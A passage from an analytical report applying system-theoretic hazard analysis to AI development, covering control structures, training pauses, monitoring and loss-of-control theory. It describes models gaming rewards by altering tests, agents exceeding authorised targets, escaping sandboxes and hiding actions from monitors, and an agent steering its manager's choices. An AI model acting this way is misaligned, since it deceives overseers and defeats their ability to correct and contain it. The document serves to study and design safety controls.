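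Rismani and colleagues' text-to-image case shows how the controllers change. It follows a filmmaker drawing a storyboard for a client. In the product, one classifier screens the filmmaker's prompt and another screens the finished image.

| Boundary | Controllers in the diagram | One of the hazards | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Responsible AI team, product team, automated data filter | The training data contains harmful content | 22 |
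| Model integration | The same two teams, prompt classifier, image model, image classifier | The product cannot generate an image | 16 |
| Use | Client, filmmaker, viewer, image tool, finished video | The video spreads false and harmful information | 9 |

The viewer and the video are controllers only in a loose sense. The video informs the viewer but doesn't constrain anyone, so Leveson and Thomas would probably call it an output. The other two diagrams are more useful because they show people in one company constraining each other's work.

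In the data diagram, the responsible AI team sets requirements for the dataset, and the product team designs the filters and picks their thresholds. In several scenarios, the responsible AI team has too many reviews to finish on time, so the product team goes ahead with thresholds from an earlier project. In others, the product team never explains who will use the tool, so the responsible AI team has to guess what to require.

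Feedback is missing in several places. The product team gets no feedback from the image classifier, so it can't tell whether the threshold it chose is blocking the wrong pictures. Model developers often use a dataset that another group assembled at another time, and they have no way to report its faults. The data scientists also give no feedback to the responsible AI analyst, so Rismani and colleagues suggest that someone should approve the data's quality before training.

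Some faults appear only when the parts work together. Suppose the prompt classifier wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests and the image classifier wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless images that remain. Each classifier's own test shows a 5% error rate, but together they block almost 10% of the filmmaker's harmless requests.

A single fault can also cross all three boundaries. If the data filter handles English text best, it may throw out too many pictures with captions in other languages. The model then draws the subjects of those pictures badly, and an artist who needs them gets worse storyboards. The artist could complain to the company that runs the tool, but fixing the problem means changing a filter that the data team set long before, and no arrow in the diagrams connects the complaint to that filter.

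Of the 47 unsafe control actions, 38 occur before the filmmaker types anything. These counts don't measure how much of the risk arises at that stage, because they depend on how finely the analyst divides each action. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each boundary, and used interviews and one model's published data card to work out how the data is processed. The faults are plausible and a real company could check for them, but nobody has counted how often they happen.

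### What the training team can and cannot set

People in Rismani and colleagues' cases could choose the data, the learning algorithm and the measures of success, but they had little view of what the model learned from them, and little control over it. The control structure for training shows why. It has one loop inside another:

```
                 Training team
 data, reward,     |   ^   reward curves,
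 stop              v   |   sampled outputs
              Training algorithm
 changes to        |   ^   outputs and
 the weights       v   |   their scores
                   Model
```

In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm scores a batch of the model's attempts in each round and changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This inner loop may run thousands of times between human decisions. The team acts only on the outer loop, where it can change the tasks or the reward, go back to a saved copy of the model, or stop. The team has no control action that directly makes the model learn to fix bugs properly, so it can only reward something it hopes will go along with that.

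Suppose the tasks are software bugs, and the reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. The model can try to fix the bug, which makes the tests pass 40% of the time, or alter the tests, which works 90% of the time. It starts by altering the tests in 1% of attempts. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds of a strategy according to how much better it scores:

```
new odds of altering the tests  =  old odds × e^(0.9 − 0.4)
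                                =  old odds × 1.65
```

| Round | Attempts that alter the tests | Average reward | Bugs actually fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.41 | 40% |
| 5 | 11% | 0.45 | 36% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.70 | 16% |
| 15 | 95% | 0.87 | 2% |

The average reward more than doubles while the share of bugs fixed falls almost to zero. A team watching only the reward curve would think the run was going well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls this sort of behaviour reward hacking, where a model finds ways to get high rewards without achieving the intended outcome.

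The team could add a check that gives no reward when it catches an altered test. If the check catches half of them, altering a test still earns the reward 45% of the time, slightly more often than fixing the bug. Altering tests still becomes more common, but it takes about 92 rounds to reach half of all attempts instead of about nine. The trend reverses only if the check catches more than five in nine altered tests. If the bugs were easier and real fixes worked 60% of the time, catching just over a third would be enough.

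Even a good check used in the reward may recognise only one of two ways to alter a test. Training then removes that one and leaves the other, so the check reports almost no cheating. The team therefore needs some checks that play no part in the reward, such as reading a random sample of attempts. Barrett and colleagues also think that tests for deception and methods for examining a model's internal workings suit development better than operation.

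### A model that can act before release

A model that trains with software tools can do damage during training, so the training stage needs some of the controls that people usually associate with operation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on its main reinforcement learning runs. It has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation that uses tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026.

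OpenAI says that small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding a concern. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

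The rule about pausing is sensible because staff then know what to do when they are unsure. Its weakness is that the model can keep acting for an hour after the system first detects something, if both steps take the full time allowed. Monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it covers, which gives a company under pressure a reason to cut it.

### Pausing a training run

OpenAI also used the strongest control action available at this stage, which is to stop training. It did so twice within three months:

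| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped research runs of its most advanced models if they could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| By 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new requirements |
| 20 September | Paused again after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet |
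| 1 October | Resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described the August measures as a pause in frontier training. The pause was partial, since OpenAI delayed the largest training runs but continued smaller ones. OpenAI says it used the time to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training.

A pause can be unsafe in all four ways that STPA identifies. A team may fail to order it, order it too late or end it too soon. The team may also pause the wrong work, such as the safety tests that would show whether training can resume. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which reduces the risk of pausing the wrong work.

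Ending a pause is a harder decision than starting one, because the controller needs evidence that something has changed. The September escape came 23 days after the large run restarted, so the August measures had not closed every route to the internet. For the second restart, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an offline training environment and a campaign in which the company's strongest models tried to break out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the models found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

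That statement is only as reliable as the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, in a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. So at the second restart, OpenAI was still both the controller of the run and the main source of evidence that it was safe.

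On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a developer should instead have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea before deployment, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) did when it asked developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop.

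METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three companies' policies already set conditions for halting development when safeguards were insufficient. A safety case changes what happens when information is missing. If a monitor fails unnoticed, a team that stops training only after an alert will continue the run, because no alert comes. Under a safety case, the team could not proceed until it had shown that the monitor works.

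A safety case can also become a formality, because the people who want the run to continue are likely to write it and may choose the evidence that supports them. The safety case constrains them only if someone else can reject it. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, and said it was still working on the framework. Its guidelines therefore describe good practice but don't yet give anyone the power to stop a run.

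### What the next team believes about the model

When evaluation ends, the people who run the product inherit a decision to release it and a set of beliefs about what the model does. These beliefs become their process model.

These beliefs can lose their conditions as they are passed on. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The report of this result also warns that models may recognise a test, which limits how far such results generalise. An operator who remembers the result but forgets the warning will trust the model too much.

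OpenAI also turned the Hugging Face incident into a new test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. The test is a useful way to feed lessons from an accident back into evaluation. Astra's result doesn't show that it never exceeds its limits, since a model that does so 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 attempts in a row. The test also becomes less informative if later models train on similar tasks.

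An update to an AI model can make a user's correct belief about it false. Suppose a hospital has found that infants with a sepsis score above 70 have a one-in-seven chance of infection, and its physicians order a blood culture above that score. The developer then releases a version that is better at ranking infants by risk but gives higher scores overall, so a score above 70 now means a one-in-twenty chance. The developer's tests show an improvement, and the screen looks the same. The physicians keep using the threshold chosen for the old version and order far more unnecessary cultures, so care gets worse even though the model has improved.

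Rismani and colleagues see this as the main kind of loss scenario that AI adds to ordinary STPA. Retraining, updates or wider use changes what the model does faster than people change the safeguards around it. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a formal procedure for managing changes, and treat the lack of either as an early warning. The hospital could use a short procedure in which the developer announces the new version, the hospital runs it alongside the old one on recent patients, someone resets the threshold, and the old version stays available for a while.

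Developers also need feedback from the system's use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where this worked well. While staff were trying out a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, made new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions, and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access.

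That loop was short because the users worked for the developer. Outside users, such as a filmmaker or a hospital, may not know whether a bad result comes from the model, the filter or the prompt. Their complaints go to customer support, which may record them as user mistakes. A report should at least identify the version, the input and the harm, and someone at the developer should be responsible for passing it to the team that can act on it.

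### Switching a model off

Switching off a model at retirement doesn't undo what it started. A coding agent may leave behind accounts and scheduled jobs. Other software may still send requests to the model, and neighbouring companies may have come to rely on its checks.

When retiring a model, it is safer to list what depends on it, move that work elsewhere, revoke the model's access and delete the records last. If the owner deletes the logs first, nobody can find the accounts that the agent created. The owner can check the list of dependencies by switching the model off for an hour at a quiet time, with staff ready to turn it back on, and seeing what else stops.

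A model can also be retired too late, as when its developer stops maintaining it while a hospital still uses it. The model keeps raising alarms, but nobody retrains it as the patients change. The developer, who was the upper controller, has left the control structure before the model it controlled. A contract could prevent this by requiring the developer to give notice and the hospital to stop using the model by a fixed date.

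### When a model helps to build its successor

The last column of the stage table used to be almost empty for the early stages, when people wrote the code and labelled the data. AI companies now report that their models do much of this work:

- Anthropic wrote in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May.
- In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The work takes place under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.
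- OpenAI reported that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on them.

The companies produced all these figures themselves, and the figures measure different things. The share of code shows who wrote it but not who decided what it should do. Spending shows how much the researchers use the agents, whether or not the results are useful.

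A control structure asks something else, namely what the current model can change about the next one and how people would notice a mistake:

| Job of the current model | What it influences in its successor | A check that people could make |
|---|---|---|
| Filter or label data | What the successor can learn from | Read samples of what it kept and what it removed |
| Write training code | How the training algorithm works | Review the code and repeat a run with a known result |
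| Grade attempts | The reward | Include attempts whose correct grade is known |
| Watch the run | The alerts that lead people to pause | Stage harmless violations and count the alerts |

Grading gives the current model the most direct influence over its successor, because its scores guide every change to the successor's weights. In the software example, if the grader failed to detect altered tests, the share of attempts that alter them would rise from 1% to 95% in 15 rounds. If the resulting model later graded its own successor, it might also reward altered tests and so pass on a fault that no one chose.

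There is still a good case for using AI in these jobs. People can't read every action in a large training run, and OpenAI's agents found ways out of their sandboxes that its staff had missed. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so that safeguards improve as the models do. Similar models may share blind spots, however. Using a grader from a different model family would help, as would keeping some tests that no model helped write.

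OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. This keeps people at the top of the control structure, but an instruction such as "make the model better at long tasks" leaves most decisions to the level below. If an agent picks the experiments, runs them and summarises the results, the people above it would rely mainly on its summaries to know what happened. They would have the authority to redirect the work but little independent information about when to do so.

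STPA has so far offered little on the most advanced version of this arrangement, since Barrett and colleagues leave out systems that improve themselves or modify their own training. OpenAI thinks companies should have to track publicly how close they are to such systems. That tracking would be more useful if it included figures on human control, such as the share of AI-written changes to a company's training code that a person read before they took effect, and how many deliberately planted faults those readers caught.

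## Does modelling control in this way find risks that other methods miss?

Almost any careful examination of a system turns up hazards, so a list of hazards is weak evidence for the method that produced it. What matters is how that list differs from what the same people would have found some other way. Researchers can look for a difference in several places, and each can mislead:

| Measure | Why it matters | How it can mislead |
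|---|---|---|
| Number of hazards | Engineers can't fix a hazard they have missed | An analyst can split one hazard into five |
| Kinds of hazard | Two methods may cover each other's gaps | The extra kinds may be trivial |
| Accidents avoided | This is the purpose of the analysis | Nobody can count accidents that didn't happen |
| Agreement between analysts | The result shouldn't depend on who did the work | Analysts may share a blind spot |
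| Cost | The same hours could pay for another safeguard | Totals may leave out training and repairs |

### What older methods ask

Engineers usually compare STPA with three older methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through the parts of a system and work out how each could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the design with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to look for ways the system could depart from what its designers intended.

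Analysts using FMEA on the English chemical reactor would ask what happens if the water valve jams, and those using a fault tree would start with the overheated reactor. A HAZOP team would ask about "less" cooling water and so reach the hazard that occurred, but they would still have to think of the software's response to an alarm as a cause. STPA directly prompts analysts to consider that cause, because opening the water valve is a control action that can come too late. The older methods can therefore reach hazards in which nothing breaks, so the question is how often their users find them.

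### Tests on flaws that the analysts didn't know about

In 2022 Faisal Jamal, Kamran Arif and colleagues compared HAZOP with STPA on a real system that had had a costly incident. According to the abstract on MIT's website, independent expert teams applied the two methods without knowing about the flaws that had caused the incident. STPA found hazardous behaviour by people and automation that HAZOP missed, and led to recommendations that would have prevented the incident. Neither team could fit its analysis to a known cause, so this is better evidence than a demonstration. But the study covers only one system, and the difference in results may come from the people on each team.

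*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports a broader exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Specialists from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian aviation regulators and the International Civil Aviation Organization learned STPA and applied it to real systems. These systems had already been through the standard safety assessment but had later shown flaws in operation, which the specialists learned about only after their analysis. The specialists found real flaws that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked. More than 80% of the specialists had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment, so inexperience with the older methods doesn't explain the result.

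According to MIT's summary, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff used STPA in 2021, after seminars and workshops, to find real flaws in instrumentation and control designs that teams using traditional methods had overlooked.

Tests like the FAA's favour STPA because they use flaws that came to light in operation, which are almost by definition flaws that the standard assessment missed. Suppose a design has 100 flaws, and two equally good methods would each find 70% of them independently. The standard method goes first and finds 70, which engineers fix. The other method then finds 21 of the remaining 30, so it appears better even though the two are equally good. Reversing the order would give the standard method the same advantage. A fair test has to include flaws that the standard method caught. The HAZOP study avoids part of this problem because both teams started from scratch.

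The FAA exercise also relied on surveys. Most participants believed that STPA would catch the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice does, but they already knew what those problems were.

John Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook* and all three reports. The findings may still be right, but whoever chose the systems presumably knew their flaws and could have unintentionally steered the analysts towards them.

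### Google's pilot

Google first used STPA in 2020, to look for design flaws that could cause outages. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two engineers worked on Google's pilot part-time for five months, and that the defects they found would probably have allowed Google to prevent at least four major incidents if they had done the analysis at the start. These figures come from Google's own account, which Thomas co-wrote.

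Four incidents are hard to judge without knowing the total. Finding a defect also prevents an incident only if someone believes the finding, ranks it above other work and repairs the defect correctly. If each of those steps happens 80% of the time, only about two of the four incidents would have been avoided. *The demon of the gaps*, a blog post on software reliability, argues against estimating a technique's effect from the share of past incidents it would have prevented. It proposes thinking of reliability work as improving the odds.

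A later analysis at Google is easier to judge because the flaw is public. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes how Google Maps learns of closed roads. An outside supplier sends a full list of closures, called a snapshot. Software compares it with the previous snapshot and passes on only the differences. Suppose 25th Street appears on the list for the first time, but the instruction to close it never takes effect on the map. The next snapshot also contains 25th Street, so the software finds no difference and sends nothing. The map keeps showing the street as open until the closure ends.

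In the software's process model, the last snapshot matched the map, and the software had no feedback from the map to correct this. Klein and colleagues added that feedback to the design. They say that no component had failed and that they made the fix before any incident.

Google describes an outage in 2021 with a similar cause. A program trimmed the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. It received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and scheduled a cut for several weeks later, so that someone could object, but nobody was told about it. Engineers had closely studied the program's rule for setting quotas, but had examined the feedback it received much less. Google has since found this pattern in more and more of its systems.

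### What it costs

*STPA for Program Management* (2025) reports a modest time commitment for analysing a programme that curates training materials on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week.

| Analysis | Effort | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's pilot | Two engineers, part-time for five months | Defects linked to at least four major incidents |
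| Google's complex systems | Engineer-weeks for each | Hundreds of scenarios in total |
| Road closures on Google Maps | 26 engineer-hours | Design flaws fixed before an incident |
| Generative AI training programme | About 50 hours over four months | An accurate analysis, "not exhaustive" |

These totals don't show what it takes to learn the method. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, reports that two days were too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure, and that choosing the right level of detail was hard to teach. Perhaps the biggest challenge was that each of the seven people in the first class modelled a completely different system, and the instructors had to learn enough about each one to give useful feedback. When Google offered a three-day workshop on the whole method, about half of those who registered came. Most who attended enjoyed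 it but didn't go on to try STPA on their own systems.

Finding more hazards can also put a company at a disadvantage. The specialists in the FAA exercise thought manufacturers were reluctant to show regulators a more effective method, because new concerns could lengthen certification and bring more scrutiny. AI developers who have to justify a release may face the same incentive.

### Evidence on AI systems

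For AI, the published work is mostly demonstrations by people who use or adapt the method. The bomb-plot example, the coding-agent study and the sepsis, insulin and storyboard cases show that analysts can complete an STPA of an AI system and identify plausible hazards. They were not designed to test whether an FMEA of the same system would have missed those hazards.

Rismani and colleagues knew of only a few earlier applications of the method to AI systems. They piloted their guideline and used the feedback to improve its wording. In a stronger study, AI developers who had no part in writing the guideline would use it to analyse their own product. A year later, the researchers would check which hazards had led to a change and which incidents the analysis had missed. Google's experience suggests that they should also count how many developers finish the analysis.

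### When a language model does the analysis

STPA is tedious because the analyst must ask four questions about every control action and then identify causes for every unsafe action found. Language models can draft the answers quickly, as one did in the coding-agent study. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* tests a tool built for this work, and was co-written by Cody Fleming, who developed STECA.

The tool's model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. Ordinary software then creates four empty slots for every control action in the structure, one for each kind of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This ensures that the model considers every slot, but the slots cover only the control structure it has drawn. If it leaves out the night staff at the bank, the software creates no slots for them.

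Five AI models analysed an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller under the same instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system and GPT-4o listed 45. If each entry took ten minutes to review, an engineer would need about 30 hours for the longer list and seven and a half for the shorter one. The counts don't show which list contains more real dangers. When the researchers repeated the runs with four of the models, the number of entries usually changed little, so a model can produce consistent counts that still differ greatly from those of other models.

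Some errors are easy to overlook in the finished analysis. One model's answers were cut off in eight slots, and the software marked those slots as not applicable. The log records the cut-offs, but a reader who doesn't check it may conclude that those actions can't be unsafe.

The researchers wrote 21 principles for the model, including one against fabrication, and tested them with 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes. The average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, and the share of fully safe responses rose from 10% to 80%. Generic instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. Good instructions can't replace an engineer's review, because 20% of the responses still weren't fully safe, although this isn't the tool's ordinary error rate because the requests were deliberately difficult.

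An earlier experiment had suggested that the full set of principles made the tool recognise more of the hazards in its own design, but that result disappeared under more controlled settings. The tool covered six of eight target themes with no principles and three with the full set. The researchers scored coverage by keyword search, which can show that an analysis mentions a theme but not whether the hazard it describes is real.

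### What agreement can reveal

When two teams analyse a system independently, the overlap between their lists helps to estimate what both have missed. Suppose team A finds 40 scenarios, team B finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. Team B found half of A's scenarios, so it may have found about half of all scenarios:

```
estimated total  =  40 × 30 / 20  =  60
found by either  =  40 + 30 − 20  =  50
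still missing    =  60 − 50       =  10
```

The estimate is too low if some scenarios are hard for everyone to see, which is likely when both teams have the same training or use similar language models. It also depends on recognising when the teams have described the same scenario in different words. If someone matches only 10 of the 20 shared scenarios, the estimated total doubles to 120.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* had this problem. It first compared results by matching identifiers, so it reported total disagreement when two models gave the same controller different names. It now matches shared words, but on most kinds of item this still finds 43 to 61 percentage points less agreement than a comparison by meaning. A low agreement figure may therefore be due more to the matching method than to differences between the analysts.

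### Better method or closer attention?

Supporters of STPA argue that it should find different hazards because it makes analysts ask what each controller believes and how it would learn that the belief is wrong. Google's engineers had often neglected these questions, and an FMEA that covers only broken parts would not lead analysts to them.

Sceptics can reply that the people in these studies had seminars, coaching, a fresh view of the system and time set aside to look for problems, any of which might help with any method. Google's usual alternative was to learn from past outages, so its results mainly compare STPA with finding flaws after they cause failures. An FMEA would also have found the Google Maps flaw if the analysts had thought to include the instruction to close a road, as well as the programs that send and receive it, and had considered what happens if that instruction gets lost.

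The claim that other methods cannot find interaction hazards is therefore too strong. More plausibly, STPA makes people less likely to overlook these hazards, especially missing feedback, and that is enough to justify adding it to an existing analysis. Much of that benefit may come from drawing the control structure alone. Holthaus, one of Klein's co-authors, describes a control structure with only four boxes in which the team immediately noticed that one controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions.

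If attention matters more than the method, a team with equal time and coaching should do as well with FMEA as with STPA. If the method matters, STPA should be better at finding flaws in how working parts interact, but little or no better at finding broken parts. Researchers could test which explanation is right by planting both kinds of flaw in a design, but they would need many teams, because results vary by chance. With ten planted flaws, two equally good teams that each find 60% on average will differ by at least two flaws about half the time.

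## When does the model of control stop matching reality?

A control structure diagram shows the same arrow from a reviewer to an AI agent whether the reviewer can stop the agent or only has a job title that suggests they can. Ashby's four conditions for control help distinguish these cases, but each condition has to hold when the controller needs it.

| The controller needs | What counts as enough | How an arrow can lack it |
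|---|---|---|
| A goal | The controller wants the process kept within the limit | A supervisor's bonus depends only on output |
| The power to act | Some available action removes the hazard, and the controller can afford to take it | A company may switch a model off but cannot run its service without it |
| Timely feedback | News of a problem arrives while a correction can still help | The logs arrive the next morning |
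| An adequate process model | The controller can roughly predict what each action will do | Nobody has told the controller about an update |

*Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) takes a similar list from Rasmussen. People can prevent a loss only if the system's design lets them detect that something is wrong, gives them accurate information in time and lets them intervene. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, a tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement. The operators were highly trained, but without power they lost both their instruments and the equipment they needed to act, so a control diagram drawn the day before would have shown feedback and control links that no longer worked.

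### Corrections that arrive late

Late feedback can make a controller's corrections push the process further from its target. Suppose AI agents draft replies to a company's customers, and a team of people can check 1,000 replies an hour. One morning the agents start sending 1,100. Every hour, a supervisor changes the agents' quota according to the latest report:

```
x(k+1)  =  x(k) − K · x(k−d)
```

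Here x(k) is the number of replies over 1,000 in hour k, K is the strength of the correction, and d is the age of the report in hours. To be safe, the supervisor sets K at 1.2, so she cuts the quota by 120 for every 100 replies over 1,000.

| Hour | K = 1.2, current report | K = 1.2, report one hour old | K = 0.25, report one hour old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −20 | 100 | 100 |
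| 2 | 4 | −20 | 75 |
| 3 | −1 | −140 | 50 |
| 4 | 0 | −116 | 31 |
| 5 | 0 | 52 | 19 |
| 6 | 0 | 191 | 11 |

The rule almost eliminates the excess after two hours when reports are current, but makes it grow when they are an hour old. By hour 2 the agents are already below 1,000, but the supervisor's report describes hour 1 and still shows 100 too many, so she cuts the quota again. By hour 12 the excess is 333.

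For a delay of one hour, the error changes by a factor z each hour, where z² − z + K = 0. If K is above a quarter, the solutions are complex, so the error swings back and forth. The swings change in size by a factor of √K each hour, so they die out only if K is below 1. At K = 1.2 they grow by about 10% an hour. The limit on K is 2 with no delay and about 0.62 with a delay of two hours. For a delay of d hours, it is 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)).

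Faster agents make the same delay more harmful, even if the people above them react as quickly as before. If the agents' output can change as much in ten minutes as it used to in an hour, an hour-old report is six steps old and K has to stay below 0.24. The supervisor must then make such small corrections that a real problem lasts a long time.

In *Control Inversion* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre imagines an extreme case of this, in which a chief executive experiences time at one-fiftieth the company's rate. An hour the executive spends reading a report is 50 hours for the company. If the company's situation changes daily, the report is two changes out of date before the executive decides anything.

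A controller can do better by remembering recent corrections that the reports do not yet show. In hour 2, the supervisor could work out that the report shows 100 too many but she has since cut 120, so the true figure is about −20. Her corrections would then work as well as they do with current reports, only an hour later. But this relies on her process model, and she will be wrong if the agents' output has also changed for a reason she doesn't know about.

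People can also leave the fast loop to a machine. Leveson gives the example of military aircraft that designers make unstable to improve manoeuvrability. Pilots can't move the control surfaces quickly enough to fly these aircraft, so automation moves the surfaces and the pilots manage the automation. Similarly, software could limit what an agent does each second while people set the limit. The diagram should then show people controlling that software, not the agent's individual actions.

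Slow institutions can restrain fast agents if the agents can't proceed without them. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that compulsory approvals slow a very capable system more than a less capable one. A researcher who needs a week to prepare each experiment can get a two-day permit in the meantime, but an AI that prepares in a minute has to wait nearly the full two days. The paper recommends physical keys and rules that require several people to authorise an action. It makes an exception for purely digital settings such as automated financial transfers, where an agent with the right credentials may meet no such barrier.

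The equation also applies only when the error can still be corrected. If an agent publishes customers' medical records in the first minute, the next report can only help prevent a second leak. The command may work perfectly but come too late to prevent the damage, like the stop order to the coding agent.

### How many responses does a controller need?

Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns how many different responses a controller has. Suppose the weather adds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees to a tank of water, and a cooler can remove 0, 2 or 4. Even if the cooler always makes the best choice, the tank ends up either on target or one degree too warm. Six disturbances divided by three responses gives two possible temperatures. A cooler with two settings would leave at least three, and holding the tank at a single temperature would take six settings.

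If any given response leads to a different result for each disturbance, a controller with R responses to D disturbances can't reduce the number of different results below D/R. The controller also has to know which disturbance has occurred to choose the right response.

People can sometimes control an AI more capable than they are, even if it can do more things than they have responses to, because one response can often deal with many disturbances. Revoking an agent's credentials, for example, stops many kinds of account misuse, including ones nobody anticipated. A less capable controller can therefore be enough when a crude response is safe. When it isn't, as with the insulin pump, which can't be switched off without harm, the controller needs a wider range of responses and enough knowledge to choose among them.

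Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in operation, and argue that only the second counts towards Ashby's law. A heating system powerful enough for a blizzard will not cope with one if someone has configured it never to run at full power. The authority to shut down an AI can be equally useless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps this authority but has no acceptable way to continue essential services after a shutdown.

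A controller can also limit what the process can do. An agent with no access to payments can't make a bad payment, so its controller doesn't need a way to respond to one. But Chin and colleagues point out that tighter rules leave a system less able to cope with surprises. For example, a delivery driver who may not leave the planned route can't get around a closed road.

Companies already constrain people who know more than their managers. A hospital manager who can't perform an operation can still decide who may operate, require a second surgeon's opinion and compare death rates. Chin and colleagues describe how a delivery company, without steering the trucks itself, sets its drivers' routes and pays them bonuses for meeting targets. Barrett and colleagues note that analysts have used STPA on organisations in which one chief executive controls thousands of people, and compare this to a weaker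 intelligence controlling a stronger one.

This comparison refutes the idea that a controller must know more than what it controls, but it is much weaker evidence that the same methods would work on a very capable AI. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI may differ from people in speed, in how hard it pursues an objective and in the scale on which it can deceive. Companies also rely on employees to check one another and to object when something seems wrong. A thousand copies of one model may all miss a problem that at least one of a thousand employees would probably notice.

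### An AI that can predict its controller

An AI agent that has learned how its controller makes decisions might behave differently when it is being monitored, unlike an oven, which doesn't change its behavior because someone is reading the thermometer. Chin and colleagues cite Roger Conant and Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem, which holds that a good controller must have a model of what it controls. If an agent has a better model of its manager than the manager has of the agent, the agent may be better placed to do the controlling.

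This can happen without any deception. Suppose an agent offers a manager three suppliers each week and has learned that she nearly always picks the one with the middle price. The diagram has a downward arrow labelled "choose supplier", and the manager does choose, but the agent can largely determine who gets the contract by listing its favourite between a cheaper and a more expensive supplier. The company could check for this by sometimes asking a colleague to compile the list and seeing whether different suppliers win.

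Aguirre calls the extreme case "control inversion", in which an AI comes to control the people who were supposed to control it. He defines meaningful human control by five abilities: people can understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that they would not have this control over a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, for three reasons:

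- Control puts people in conflict with an opponent that is faster and better at strategy.
- Even if the AI shared their goals, they couldn't follow its work quickly or deeply enough for their decisions to mean much.
- Competition pushes companies to delegate more and to spend less effort on control.

Aguirre thinks people would lose the conflict in the first argument whatever constraints they start with, which seems too strong. A prisoner can be cleverer than every guard and still not get out of the cell. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries* similarly argues that even an AI that could manipulate people would have to get past institutional and technical barriers before gaining decisive control. The second argument is harder to answer because, even with a friendly AI behind perfect barriers, people could refuse its proposals but would not know which ones to refuse.

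Aguirre allows that developers might keep control by mathematically verifying their systems and expanding capabilities slowly. He thinks this would require almost completely reversing current priorities and practices.

If he is right, a control structure for a superintelligence would describe something that nobody could build. Barrett and colleagues reply that modelling could still help designers realise that a system would be uncontrollable and that they should not build it. This reply fits awkwardly with their statement that the framework is not meant to settle whether anyone should train or deploy more capable systems. They also leave open whether the framework applies to such systems at all.

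The reply works only if analysts are willing to leave an arrow out. A team that wants to go ahead can write "oversight detects deception" beside an upward arrow, and the diagram will look complete. It would be safer to treat every arrow as missing until someone has shown by testing that the controller meets all four conditions.

### When nobody is at the top

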